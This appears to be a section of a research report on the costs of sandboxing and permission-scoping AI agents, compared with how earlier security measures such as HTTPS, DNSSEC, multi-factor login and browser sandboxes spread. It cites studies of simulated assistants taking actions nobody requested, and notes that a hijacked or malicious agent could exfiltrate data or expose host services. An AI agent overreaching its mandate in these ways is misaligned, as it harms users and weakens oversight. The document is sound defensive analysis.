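An agent may run many short scripts. If each takes 50 milliseconds, a 125-millisecond startup takes two and a half times as long as the script itself. *Sandlock* (2026) describes this problem for both containers and microVMs, though it promotes a lighter alternative. The delay matters most when a program launches the scripts in bulk. If the model has to generate output between scripts, most of the user's wait is still for the model.

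Large container images are a more serious problem. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, ran Claude Code on 144 software engineering tasks, each in its own container. Preparing the container and starting the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time, about as much as the model's reasoning. Most of the preparation was changing file ownership in images of 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes. The measured times exclude downloading the images, so a company that had not already downloaded them would wait longer.

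This result is far from the 3% in the example, but it is weak evidence about the overhead of a stronger boundary. The tasks ran in containers, not microVMs, and the delay came from giving every task its own copy of a very large set of files. A developer who runs an agent directly on a laptop avoids this delay because the files are already there.

Engineers can remove much of this delay with enough effort. Huang and colleagues sampled DeepSeek's images and found that sandboxes read only 4% to 13% of the data, so DeepSeek fetches data when a sandbox first needs it. In a test with 8,192 containers, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes this way, compared with more than an hour when complete images were downloaded first. DeepSeek already had a fast shared storage system to build on, but most companies would have to buy something similar or accept the delay.

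Sandboxes pose a different problem for agents that try to make programs faster, because these agents need accurate timings. Most sandboxes are idle at any given moment, so a provider can save money by putting more of them on a machine than it could serve at once. When several become busy together, they slow one another down. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TideSand* that an agent may then attribute the slowdown to the program it is testing.

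A provider can prevent this by reserving full resources for every sandbox, but most of them then sit unused. Li and colleagues' system instead delays each tool call until the machine has enough free resources to run it. It completed between 3.8 and 10 times as much work as full reservation on the same hardware, and the timings stayed accurate. Much of the overhead that seems to come from isolation may therefore come from poor scheduling.

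### File access, memory and price

*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that running healthcare agents under gVisor, a user-space kernel, added 2 to 5 milliseconds to the opening of a network connection, while each model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Sequential file reads were roughly 20% to 40% slower, but this hardly mattered because the agents spent their time waiting for the model.

Coding agents read more files. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, tools accounted for 13% to 24% of the total time, so if gVisor slowed every tool by 40%, a task would take about 5% to 10% longer. Some build tools could do worse because they depend on obscure details of the operating system. *Sandlock* warns that gVisor causes compatibility problems for them as well as delays.

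MicroVMs also use more memory than containers. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a single server. These counts don't show that a microVM needs four times as much memory, since the two kinds of sandbox do different work and Huang and colleagues don't regard either number as a hard limit. They identify two sources of wasted memory in microVMs. The host and the virtual machine may each keep a copy of the same file, and memory that a program frees inside the virtual machine doesn't automatically return to the host. Sharing one copy of each file reduced peak memory use by 40% in a test, but peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%.

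The agent's own tools often need far more memory than the sandbox does. Zheng and colleagues measured about 185 megabytes for the agent software when idle and peaks of 2 to 4 gigabytes during demanding tool calls. An agent without a sandbox would need this memory too.

The same confusion can arise with prices. Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on a benchmark of command-line tasks and calculated the share of the total cost that went to the sandbox's processors and memory. It was 16.4% for GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% for GPT-6 Luna. These figures cover all the computing the agent's tools need, most of which a company would pay for even without isolation. If isolation made that computing 20% more expensive, the total cost would rise by about 3%, 7% and 15% respectively.

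Isolation could still start to look expensive, because models are getting cheaper much faster than servers. Li and colleagues found that among models reaching a fixed benchmark score, the cheapest released in July 2026 cost about one-fortieth as much per token as the cheapest released in November 2025. Cloud computing prices stayed about the same. A company's sandbox bill can therefore become a larger share of its spending on agents even if the bill doesn't rise.

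Small companies may face a high minimum price for using Firecracker. Most cloud servers are virtual machines, and Firecracker can run inside one only if the provider allows it. Otherwise the company must rent a whole physical machine. Moore and Zenla put the lowest price for one from AWS at more than $4 an hour in early 2025, compared with less than a cent for the smallest ordinary server. Running it all year would cost at least $35,000. The physical machine is far more powerful, so it is poor value only for a company with too few agents to use its capacity. Such a company could use gVisor or rent ready-made sandboxes instead.

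### Making a sandbox fit existing work

While designing a sandbox for the Mac, Prasakis (2026, *SideKernel*) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Only 26 of them (38%) used a sandbox, and another 7 had used one before. Of these 33 people, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 had to set up their tools, settings and logins again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Fewer mentioned performance. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

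Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 60 percent had never considered one, and about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. A faster or cheaper sandbox wouldn't help people who have never thought of using one, unless the vendor turned it on by default.

Prasakis regards the survey as anecdotal. He recruited people through his own contacts, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of them worked in security. Developers in general probably use sandboxes less than the respondents do. The respondents also described their own coding agents, so their complaints may not apply to a company that wants to isolate a billing agent.

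He then checked whether five sandboxes could perform 23 everyday functions related to these complaints. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, which Prasakis wrote, each performed 19, and the other three performed 12. Because he also chose the functions, the scores matter less than the failures he recorded. Before starting three of the sandboxes, a user had to list the network ports a program would need. Copying a file into a running sandbox could mean opening another terminal, remembering the sandbox's name and working out where the file should go.

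When a file changed on the host, none of the five sent a notice to programs inside the sandbox. Some development tools rely on these notices to rebuild a website after every edit. A developer who didn't know about the limitation could easily waste an afternoon looking for a fault in working code.

Making a sandbox more convenient can make it less secure. When a program in SideKernel opens a network port, the port automatically becomes available on the host. This removes one of the most common complaints, but Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use it to expose harmful services on the host. SideKernel also gives the agent full access to the current project folder, so it can destroy everything in it, but an agent that couldn't change the project would be of little use to a developer.

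Keeping credentials out of a sandbox can take extra work. A small program outside SideKernel adds the user's login to the agent's requests to the model, so the agent never needs to hold it. SideKernel has no equivalent for other secrets, and of the five, only Docker Sandboxes had a built-in store for them. A support agent needs credentials for the customer database and the mail service, so a company that wanted to keep these out of the sandbox might have to build its own way to do so.

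The company also can't easily predict what the agent will need. Sivaraman and colleagues analyzed 6,833 sessions in which agents wrote and ran code, and in 31% of them the agent used new software packages after its first turn. If the image lacks one of those packages and the network rules block the server that supplies it, the task fails partway through. The company can approve more destinations, but each one gives a hijacked agent another place to send data.

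Companies also have to keep their sandboxes up to date. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 102,171 different workspaces, each holding the code for a task, and the platform supplied 103 sets of tools. If every image combines a workspace with its tools, updating one tool requires rebuilding every image that contains it. DeepSeek avoided this by storing workspaces and tools separately and combining them when a sandbox starts. Similarly, if a company has 50 agents that share an internal tool, and each agent's image includes it, every update requires rebuilding 50 images instead of one.

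Some software is built to run on a full machine. DeepSeek's agents sometimes need to run Docker inside a microVM, but Docker's usual storage method didn't work on the file system the other sandboxes used, so Huang and colleagues had to give these microVMs a separate disk. Tasks involving Android needed a full virtual machine.

None of these studies recorded how many hours of work the integration took, which is the number a company would most need to decide whether isolation is worthwhile.

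### Writing permissions and keeping them current

Permission scoping takes very little computing time, but someone has to work out what each agent needs. Watching the agent work helps less with this than it would with ordinary software. Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. It followed a different strategy and changed different parts of the code each time, so permissions that exactly fitted one run could have blocked the next.

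Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried to make the rules easier to write. A language model used the descriptions of an agent's tools to sort the tools by what they can do, such as delete things or spend money, so that a user could control many tools with one plain rule. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model agreed with human reviewers about the main kind of action 90% of the time, but its full list of actions matched theirs only 69% of the time.

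In a simulation, these errors caused a rule against one kind of action to miss 14% of the tools it should have blocked and to block 4% of the tools it should have allowed. When uncertain cases went to the user, the share of prohibited tools that could run without review fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Yan concluded that the method wasn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

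In August 2026 Yan also tested how people use such rules, with 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, which included handling email and arranging a trip. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

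The 35 people in the third group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask" and 16 were "never". The "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions, but they also stopped 11 that the tasks required. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit instead of a ban on spending, would probably do better but would take longer to write.

Reading private data was an exception, since no task that day required it. A "never" rule would have blocked only unrequested actions, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". When they wrote their rules, they couldn't know that no task would require private data. A company setting a new agent's permissions is in a similar position, and broad access probably feels safer to whoever will get the complaints when the agent fails.

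People also withhold information that an agent needs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey with valid responses from 203 Americans. Participants read scenarios about a future personal assistant and decided which data it could share with which tools. They withheld passport details 54% of the time and Social Security numbers 46% of the time, even where the task required them. Many of these refusals were probably deliberate, but the assistant would still have been unable to book a flight or file a tax return.

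Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict each person's decisions, which could spare people from writing rules. Its predictions were right 85% of the time, so it would get about six wrong for an agent that needed 40 such decisions.

Permissions can also become outdated. If a company moves its customer records to a new system, its support agent stops working until someone updates the agent's access. If the company gives the agent a different job, it may forget to remove the access the old job required. Staff will quickly report an agent that has stopped working but probably won't complain about one with too much access, so excess permissions tend to accumulate. Neither Yan nor Wu and colleagues followed permissions over time, so their results don't measure the work of keeping them current.

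### What people do when an agent asks

Human approval takes much longer than starting a microVM. The participants in Yan's experiment who decided on every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that rate, approving all 40 tool calls in the earlier example would take more than 5 minutes, about twice as long as the model's own work, while starting the 40 microVMs would take 5 seconds.

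The participants didn't get very reliable protection in return:

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

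The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After Yan adjusted for the particular actions and their order, they blocked 20 percentage points fewer than the people who were asked to approve every action (95% interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the group with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Their rules did not save a statistically reliable amount of time either, although the saving might grow over many days because people write the rules only once.

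In the group with rules, 148 unrequested actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Choosing "ask" just postponed the decision to a moment when people were inclined to say yes. Yan can't explain why this group approved more than the others, and the comparison is imperfect because these participants saw only the actions that their own rules had referred to them.

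With model review, the reviewing model referred all 7 unrequested actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. These participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each, but they were no stricter than the people who had to decide on every action. Tiredness therefore can't be the whole reason people approve things they shouldn't, and reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make them careful.

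Some of these approvals were probably sincere, since many people would welcome a call to the airport to confirm their flight. Among participants who saw a prompt about that call, between 84% and 100% agreed to it. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it. Participants could not lose money or privacy in the simulation, and none of the actions came from an attacker. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people accept plausible extra actions than that they would approve the theft of a customer database, although an attacker who knew this would try to disguise the theft as one of those actions.

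Assignment to groups also wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. But the differences were slightly larger when Yan excluded these later recruits.

Wu and colleagues found a similar readiness to agree. They included unnecessary data in a quarter of the permission questions and warned participants that the assistant might ask for too much. Participants shared the unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed it was needed, and still shared it 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it wasn't. These figures depend on the researchers' judgment of what was necessary. The data also belonged to an imaginary user, and people might guard their own more closely. Even so, a prompt that correctly tells people a request is unnecessary may not stop them from granting it.

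Professionals report many of the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approving requests defeats the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

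These are self-reports from volunteers, who may not like to admit ignoring prompts. The answers also conflict in places, since 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its prompts. This isn't proof of carelessness, because 93% of the requests may have been harmless. But if they were, a user who approved everything would be right nearly every time and could learn to stop reading the prompts.

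### Why integration looks like the larger obstacle

A sandbox can reduce the need for approval, because a user has less reason to check actions that can't reach anything important. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents said they were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Cursor's sandbox cut interruptions by 40%. At 8 seconds a prompt, a sandbox that removed one prompt from the 40-call task would save more time than all 40 machine starts take.

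This benefit can become a danger if people trust the sandbox too much. Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees paid less attention to requests when the agent was in a controlled environment. Paying less attention is reasonable when a coding agent is confined to one folder, but not when a support agent has database and mail tools that reach outside the sandbox.

In the earlier example, a sandbox that broke developers' tools cost a company about $383,000 a year in lost time. If the same 100 developers each ran 20 of the 40-call tasks a day and waited for every microVM to start, the company would lose about $64,000 a year. Even that estimate is too high, because developers can do something else while an agent works, whereas they have to deal with a broken tool.

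On this evidence, the added machine time is rarely a good reason to leave an agent unisolated, except when the agent needs enormous images, constantly saves and restores its machine, or runs huge numbers of very short scripts. Integration is a more likely obstacle for companies that have seriously considered isolation, and a sandbox that blocks a necessary connection causes trouble on the first day. Permission scoping also needs continuing work, but a company can postpone much of it by starting with broad permissions and narrowing them later, and can still report that it has scoped its agents.

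The evidence is much stronger for coding agents than for agents in billing or customer support. The performance measurements come mainly from coding, research and model training, and the best list of integration problems comes from 33 people, many of whom the researcher knew. A company could learn more by giving ready-made sandboxes to a random half of its teams and recording each team's hours spent on repairs, failed tasks and approval prompts no longer needed. If the teams with sandboxes lost little time but still switched them off, integration work would not explain why.

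## Which earlier security measures spread and which stalled

If integration work keeps companies from isolating their agents, earlier security measures should have spread when a supplier had already built them into existing systems and stalled when each adopter had to integrate them itself. Three pairs of measures allow a rough test of this. The measures in each pair address related threats, but one required much less work from adopters. The test is only rough because the measures also differ in other ways, such as how much they help.

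### Encrypted web traffic and signed domain names

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the real site. The site needs a certificate for this, which is a file in which a trusted organization confirms that the operator controls the site's domain name. Operators used to buy certificates and renew them by hand. In late 2015, a non-profit called Let's Encrypt began issuing them for free, through software that requests and renews them automatically.

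HTTPS then spread quickly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS's share of page visits in Google's Chrome browser rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has hardly changed since. Free certificates became available in those years, but Chrome also began to label unencrypted sites "Not secure". Until then, site operators had paid for HTTPS while visitors got most of the benefit, so the label gave operators their own reason to switch. The overall trend can't show which change mattered more. It also counts visits rather than sites, so a few huge sites could shift it a lot.

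Effort is a likely reason some pages remain unencrypted, though probably not the only one. Chrome users on Linux made 84% of their visits over HTTPS, but the figure was nearly 97% when Thompson and colleagues left out private sites, such as a company's intranet or the settings page of a home router. On Windows it rose from 95% to 98%. Certificates for private sites are still hard to get because an address like 192.168.0.1 exists on countless networks and has no single owner for a certificate issuer to check. Private sites are also less exposed, since an attacker has to be on the local network, and their operators have no customers to frighten away.

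Some public sites stayed on HTTP even though switching to HTTPS would have been easy. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits and concluded that for many of them, switching "simply has not received attention". Many of the sites used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an encrypted page, so nobody saw a warning. Google responded with another default, announcing that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users before opening a public site without HTTPS. In a trial, the typical user saw less than one such warning a week.

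DNSSEC has done much worse. The domain name system, or DNS, translates a name such as example.com into a server's numerical address, and DNSSEC adds digital signatures that expose forged answers. Two parties have to act before it protects anyone. The domain's owner must sign its DNS records and have a fingerprint of the signing key added to the registry for the name's ending, such as .com. The resolver, a lookup server run by an internet provider or a company like Cloudflare, must check the signatures.

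In 2025, after 20 years of DNSSEC, 36% of lookups went through resolvers that check signatures, and 7% of domains were properly signed, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) from APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. The higher figure, which people in the industry often quote, mostly reflects what internet providers chose, while the 7% reflects the choices of domain owners, according to CircleID, an internet-infrastructure news site. Whisper Security, a vendor, counted 209 million names with generic endings such as .com and found that 4.7% were signed, compared with 12.6% among the most popular sites in its count.

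Domain owners and providers both gain little from adopting DNSSEC. An owner who signs a domain protects only the roughly one-third of users whose resolvers check signatures. A provider that checks signatures helps its customers only when they visit signed domains, which accounted for about 10% of the queries reaching Cloudflare's public resolver in September, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026). HTTPS didn't have this problem because browsers already supported it when free certificates arrived. HTTPS also makes DNSSEC less valuable, since a forged address usually leads to a server that can't present a valid certificate.

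Mistakes with DNSSEC can also take a domain offline. If the fingerprint at the registry doesn't match the key, resolvers that check signatures treat the whole domain as fake, and their users can't reach it. The owner therefore bears the risk of an outage as well as the expense of set-up. Some providers have stopped checking signatures. In conference slides, APNIC (2025) listed Altibox in Norway and Telkom in South Africa among them, and noted that the case for checking was unclear to some providers.

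DNSSEC has spread where someone changed these incentives. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) reports that about 60% of names in the Dutch domain, .nl, were signed by early 2023, apparently because of rewards, including money. The number of signed .com names also grew, from 1.5 million at the start of 2020 to about 7 million in 2023, but that is still about 4% of all .com names.

Automation might spread DNSSEC as it spread HTTPS. When key updates are automated, the owner's DNS software publishes the fingerprint of a new key and signs it with the old one. The registry checks the signature, makes sure the domain would still work, and updates its records without anyone filling in a form. Several national registries already do this, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and South Africa. The .com registry can't do so without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names.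 APNIC observes that most of the countries with automation have high rates of signing and checking, but countries that already cared about DNSSEC may have automated it sooner. If ICANN approves automation for .com, a jump in signing there would be much better evidence that automation increases adoption.

### Multi-factor login and network segmentation

Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Network segmentation divides a company's network into zones and limits traffic between them, so an intruder who takes over a receptionist's computer can't reach the payroll server. The company pays for both measures and gets much of the benefit, so externalities can't easily explain why one is more common than the other.

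Multi-factor login takes much less work to adopt than network segmentation. The supplier of the login system has usually built it in, and staff lose only a few seconds each time they use it. Segmenting a network requires engineers to find out which systems exchange data, write rules that allow the necessary traffic, and repair whatever the rules break. It also helped that Microsoft began turning on multi-factor login for new business customers in 2019, some financial regulators required it, and insurers started asking for it.

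The best recent figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department. Its contractor questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. Unlike most industry surveys, the survey used a random sample and included very small firms, as DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* explains. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation judged the results clear and insightful, but criticized how DSIT communicates their uncertainty.

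| Control | All businesses, 2024/25 | All businesses, 2025/26 | Large businesses, 2025/26 | Charities, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting administrator rights to specific users | 68% | 73% | 96% | 65% |
| Two-factor login | 40% | 47% | 90% | 38% |
| Separate Wi-Fi for staff and visitors | 33% | 38% | 85% | 25% |

The survey didn't measure segmentation directly, so separate Wi-Fi is only a proxy for it. Guest Wi-Fi is about the easiest form of segmentation, because many office routers offer it as a setting. A company could have it and still keep its reception desk and payroll server in the same network zone. Full segmentation is therefore probably rarer than these figures suggest, although a firm that never has visitors may not need guest Wi-Fi.

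Restricting permissions is more common than separating systems, by 35 percentage points among all businesses and by 11 among large ones (those with at least 250 employees). The smaller gap still represents about 17 of the 155 large businesses in the sample, too many to put down to chance. VentureBeat's surveys on AI agents found the same order.

Fixed costs could explain why the gap narrows. A large company can spread the cost of separating its networks over many employees, and it has specialists to do the work. Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, and some of these have one room, one router and little to separate, so they may be right to skip network separation. The pattern gives some support to the idea that larger companies should find it easier to isolate their agents, although VentureBeat's small June sample seemed to contradict it.

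The share of large businesses with separate Wi-Fi for guests and staff unexpectedly fell from 93% to 85% in a year, a change DSIT describes as statistically significant. It seems unlikely that one large company in twelve merged the two networks. A survey that compares so many controls and kinds of organization will produce a few significant changes by chance, and this may be one of them.

Multi-factor login is growing fastest among the smallest firms. The share of businesses with fewer than ten employees that use it rose from 35% to 43% in a year. Few of these businesses employ anyone in an IT role, so many probably have it because a supplier turned it on or required it.

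### What insurers asked for

Insurers may be able to correct underinvestment in security, because they pay for breaches and can refuse careless customers. According to *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by Marsh McLennan, a group that includes a large insurance broker, ransomware claims began rising in 2019 and made cover expensive and hard to find. Twelve controls then became minimum requirements. The list names multi-factor login, control of privileged accounts, backups and staff training. Segmentation has no entry of its own, and the closest is "logging and monitoring/network protections".

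Insurers enforce some of these requirements. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) describes an airport that Allianz refused to cover, partly because it lacked multi-factor login for remote access. It also cites a Sophos survey in which 76% of companies said they had increased security spending to apply for a policy. Sophos has an interest in that result because it sells security products, but Marsh McLennan's figures are consistent with it. *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (Risk & Insurance, 2025) reports that adoption of multi-factor login approached 90–100% by 2025 among organizations that filled in Marsh McLennan's questionnaire. Organizations complete the questionnaire largely in connection with insurance, so the figure is weak evidence about companies that never apply.

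Such requirements favour controls that an applicant can confirm by ticking a box. Pain and Romanosky summarize a study of American policies sold through one broker between 2019 and 2022, which found that insurers relied heavily on applicants' descriptions of their own security. Outside security ratings can predict incidents, but they had little influence on who got cover or at what price. The insurers protected themselves mainly by capping payouts. Under such policies, a company that segments its network thoroughly may pay the same premium as one that doesn't. Some policyholders also resist measures that would disrupt daily operations or require big changes to their systems, and segmentation can do both.

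Insurance can't explain all the growth of multi-factor login. In the UK survey, only 8% of the smallest businesses had a dedicated cyber policy. Another 37% had some cyber cover inside a general policy, for which insurers presumably ask fewer questions about security. Worldwide, Pain and Romanosky put the share of small and medium-sized companies with cyber insurance at about 10%. Suppliers' default settings can reach all the companies without it.

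For agents, this suggests that an insurer's questionnaire would encourage permission scoping more than isolation. An applicant with loosely scoped agents could still truthfully say that it restricts their permissions. A question about isolation would have the same problem unless the insurer specified which files and network destinations the agents must not reach.

### Browser sandboxes and sandboxes that developers write

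Browsers constantly run code from strangers, so modern browsers handle web pages in separate processes that have almost no direct access to files or devices and must go through a more trusted part of the browser for anything else. Google built this into Chrome from the first release in 2008, other browser makers followed, and adoption is now close to universal. The makers paid for the engineering, and users got the protection with an ordinary download. Most users have never heard of it.

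Chrome and Firefox both use seccomp on Linux (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025, *Playing in the Sandbox*). Seccomp lets a program give up certain system calls, which are requests to the kernel for operations such as opening files or using the network. It has been part of Linux since 2005, and any developer can use it. We can therefore compare cases that share the same mechanism and differ only in who does the work.

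Very few developers have used sandboxing. In *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) searched the source code of nearly every package available for four open-source operating systems to find programs that sandbox themselves with seccomp or its equivalents on the other systems. They also checked which processes were sandboxed at startup on a fresh installation.

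| Operating system | Packages that sandbox themselves | Packages that depend on one that does | Sandboxed processes at start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian (Linux) | 0.7% | 17% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora (Linux) | 0.6% | 37% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 1.5% | 25% | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | 0.1% | 45% | 3 of 47 |

The package figures could understate or overstate the use of sandboxing. They could understate it because some packages contain only documentation, which doesn't need sandboxing, and because the search missed restrictions that an administrator imposes from outside the program. They could overstate it because 97 of Debian's 406 sandboxed packages were versions of Firefox. Depending on a sandboxed package is also weak evidence of sandboxing. One terminal program qualified only because a long chain of dependencies linked it to a sandboxed tool for logging in to remote computers.

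The most useful comparison in the table is OpenBSD, whose sandboxing mechanism, Pledge, is simple. A program declares which broad kinds of action it will need, such as reading files, and the system kills it if it tries anything else. The developer of one small server needed 549 lines of code for seccomp, but only 96 for Pledge and its companion Unveil, which limits access to files. Even so, only 1.5% of OpenBSD's packages sandbox themselves, compared with 92% of the processes that run at start-up, so complexity is probably not the main obstacle to adoption.

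The difference is probably due to who did the work. The OpenBSD project, which cares a great deal about security, added sandboxing to the programs that come with the system, while the packages are mostly other people's software. Programs that run from start-up are also often more exposed than a game or a drawing tool, so they need a sandbox more, but a difference of 90 points is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

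SELinux, which also restricts programs on Linux, has a similar history. Its rules are outside the program, in a policy that an administrator can edit. Earlier usability research found such policies too complicated. On Android phones, however, Google and the manufacturers write the policy, and SELinux has been fully enforced since 2014 on billions of devices whose owners never configured it.

Even experts find it hard to write a sandbox. In a 2025 trial, Alhindi and Hallett gave seven developers with seccomp experience an hour to sandbox a 115-line program that checks whether a server is reachable and logs the result. Six produced something that worked, but their solutions all differed, allowing between 9 and 27 system calls and adding between 19 and 298 lines of code.

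Two developers forgot to allow the call the program uses to exit after an error, and two allowed calls that the program needs only while it starts up. One developer made both mistakes, so three of the six working sandboxes had at least one. Seven people are too few to represent developers in general, but these seven had more experience than most, so others would probably struggle more.

Developers may have to rebuild a program before they can sandbox it. With seccomp, any program that a sandboxed process starts inherits the same limits, so the developer of one small server had to split it into a sandboxed process that listens for visitors and an unsandboxed one that runs scripts. *Threadbox* (2025) proposes a more modular sandbox because existing ones are hard to apply to common software such as web servers.

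Companies have also widely adopted isolation tools they can buy ready-made. In Marsh McLennan's 2023 data, 75% of organizations had a service that opens email attachments in a sandbox before delivering them. By 2025 the share was 83%, according to Risk & Insurance.

People therefore don't seem to object to isolation itself. They accept it when somebody else has built it but rarely build it themselves. However, accepting a default is weaker evidence than making a deliberate choice. The browser sandbox also had an advantage that others lack, because web pages were never supposed to read a user's files, so confining them took away almost nothing that users wanted. Alhindi and Hallett cite interviews with 13 expert Linux users which suggest that people may abandon an application if its developers remove features, such as plug-ins, to sandbox it. An isolated agent that can no longer reach the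 billing system would be unpopular for the same reason, whoever built the sandbox.

### Whether companies adopt the controls that work

Uneven adoption would be less worrying if companies were choosing the most effective controls. Marsh McLennan tested this by matching organizations' answers about their security with a year of American insurance claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the rate of incidents among organizations without the control by the rate among those with it. A ratio of 2 means that organizations without the control had incidents twice as often. These were the ten highest ratios:

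| Control | Incident ratio | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managing administrator rights on each computer | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Security monitoring team with basic alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| Aiming to patch high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly phishing tests for staff | 1.76 | 89% |
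| Network intrusion detection | 1.67 | 88% |
| Aiming to patch critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |
| Opening email attachments in a sandbox | 1.56 | 75% |
| Monitoring team with round-the-clock and other advanced capabilities | 1.56 | 85% |

The control most strongly associated with fewer incidents was also the most widely adopted, but the two rankings otherwise match poorly. Managing administrator rights on each computer ranked second for its association with fewer incidents and second to last for adoption. Across the ten controls, the rank correlation between strength of association and adoption is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. Ten controls are too few for a precise estimate, and these ten all had fairly strong associations to begin with.

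The ratios also don't prove that the controls prevented anything. Marsh McLennan considered each control alone, although organizations that have one tend to have others. The problem is clearest for hardening, which only 4% of organizations lacked. An organization without such a common control is probably careless in other ways, so the ratio of 5.58 may mostly measure that carelessness.

Insurers demand multi-factor login, yet surprisingly, none of the three questions about it reached the top ten. Requiring it for remote access had a ratio of 1.25, but requiring it for administrators and for critical data had ratios of about 0.85, meaning organizations with these requirements had slightly more incidents than those without them. Marsh McLennan interprets such figures as no discernible effect. Organizations that answered yes to all three questions had a better combined ratio, 1.44. A partly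 adopted safeguard may provide little protection because attackers can look for a login it doesn't cover.

Later data also suggest that thorough use matters. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of computers covered by detection software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Phishing-resistant multi-factor login was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than ordinary multi-factor login. Hardening still ranked first, and incident planning ranked fifth.

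Other research also shows that companies neglect fast patching. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviewed studies that measured how well security controls work. It found that reducing and managing the systems exposed to attack was consistently the most effective measure, followed by frequent patching. Yet fewer than a quarter of the organizations Marsh McLennan studied aimed to patch high-severity flaws within a week.

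The neglected controls tend to interfere with daily work. A hurried patch can break a system, and employees without administrator rights have to ask for help to install software. Hardening can also cause trouble, but the example in Marsh McLennan's question is a tool included with Microsoft's business software, so most organizations already had the means to do it. As with agents, the looser form of permission control is common for administrator rights and the stricter form is rare. Nearly all large British businesses restrict these rights to specific users, while only 35% of the organizations in Marsh McLennan's sample managed them on each computer, though the two samples are different.

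Security chiefs have had little evidence to guide their choices. Marsh McLennan says companies used to rely on expert opinion about which controls mattered. Marsh's *Cyber catalyst report*, based on a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 people responsible for cyber risk, lists where to invest among their concerns. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Billions at stake*, a lack of data on how much controls reduce risk has made spending on them hard to justify in industrial systems.

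Many smaller businesses leave software security to their suppliers. When DSIT asked about buying software, 38% of businesses said security wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies, and only 22% considered it to a large extent. Past breaches have given them little reason to change. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and 95% put the cost at £4,000 or less. DSIT warns that a survey of this size can't reliably measure the rare, very expensive incidents that isolation and segmentation are mainly meant to contain.

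### Where the comparison with agents weakens

Agents change much faster than the systems that earlier measures protected. HTTPS took about five years to reach nearly all web traffic, and a website's need for a certificate didn't change in that time. A company that builds a sandbox for an agent may find within months that a new model or tool needs different files and connections. Rapid change can also help sandboxes spread. A vendor that updates its agent every few weeks can turn on a sandbox for all its customers at once, as Cursor did, while DNSSEC requires action by thousands of registries, providers and domain owners.

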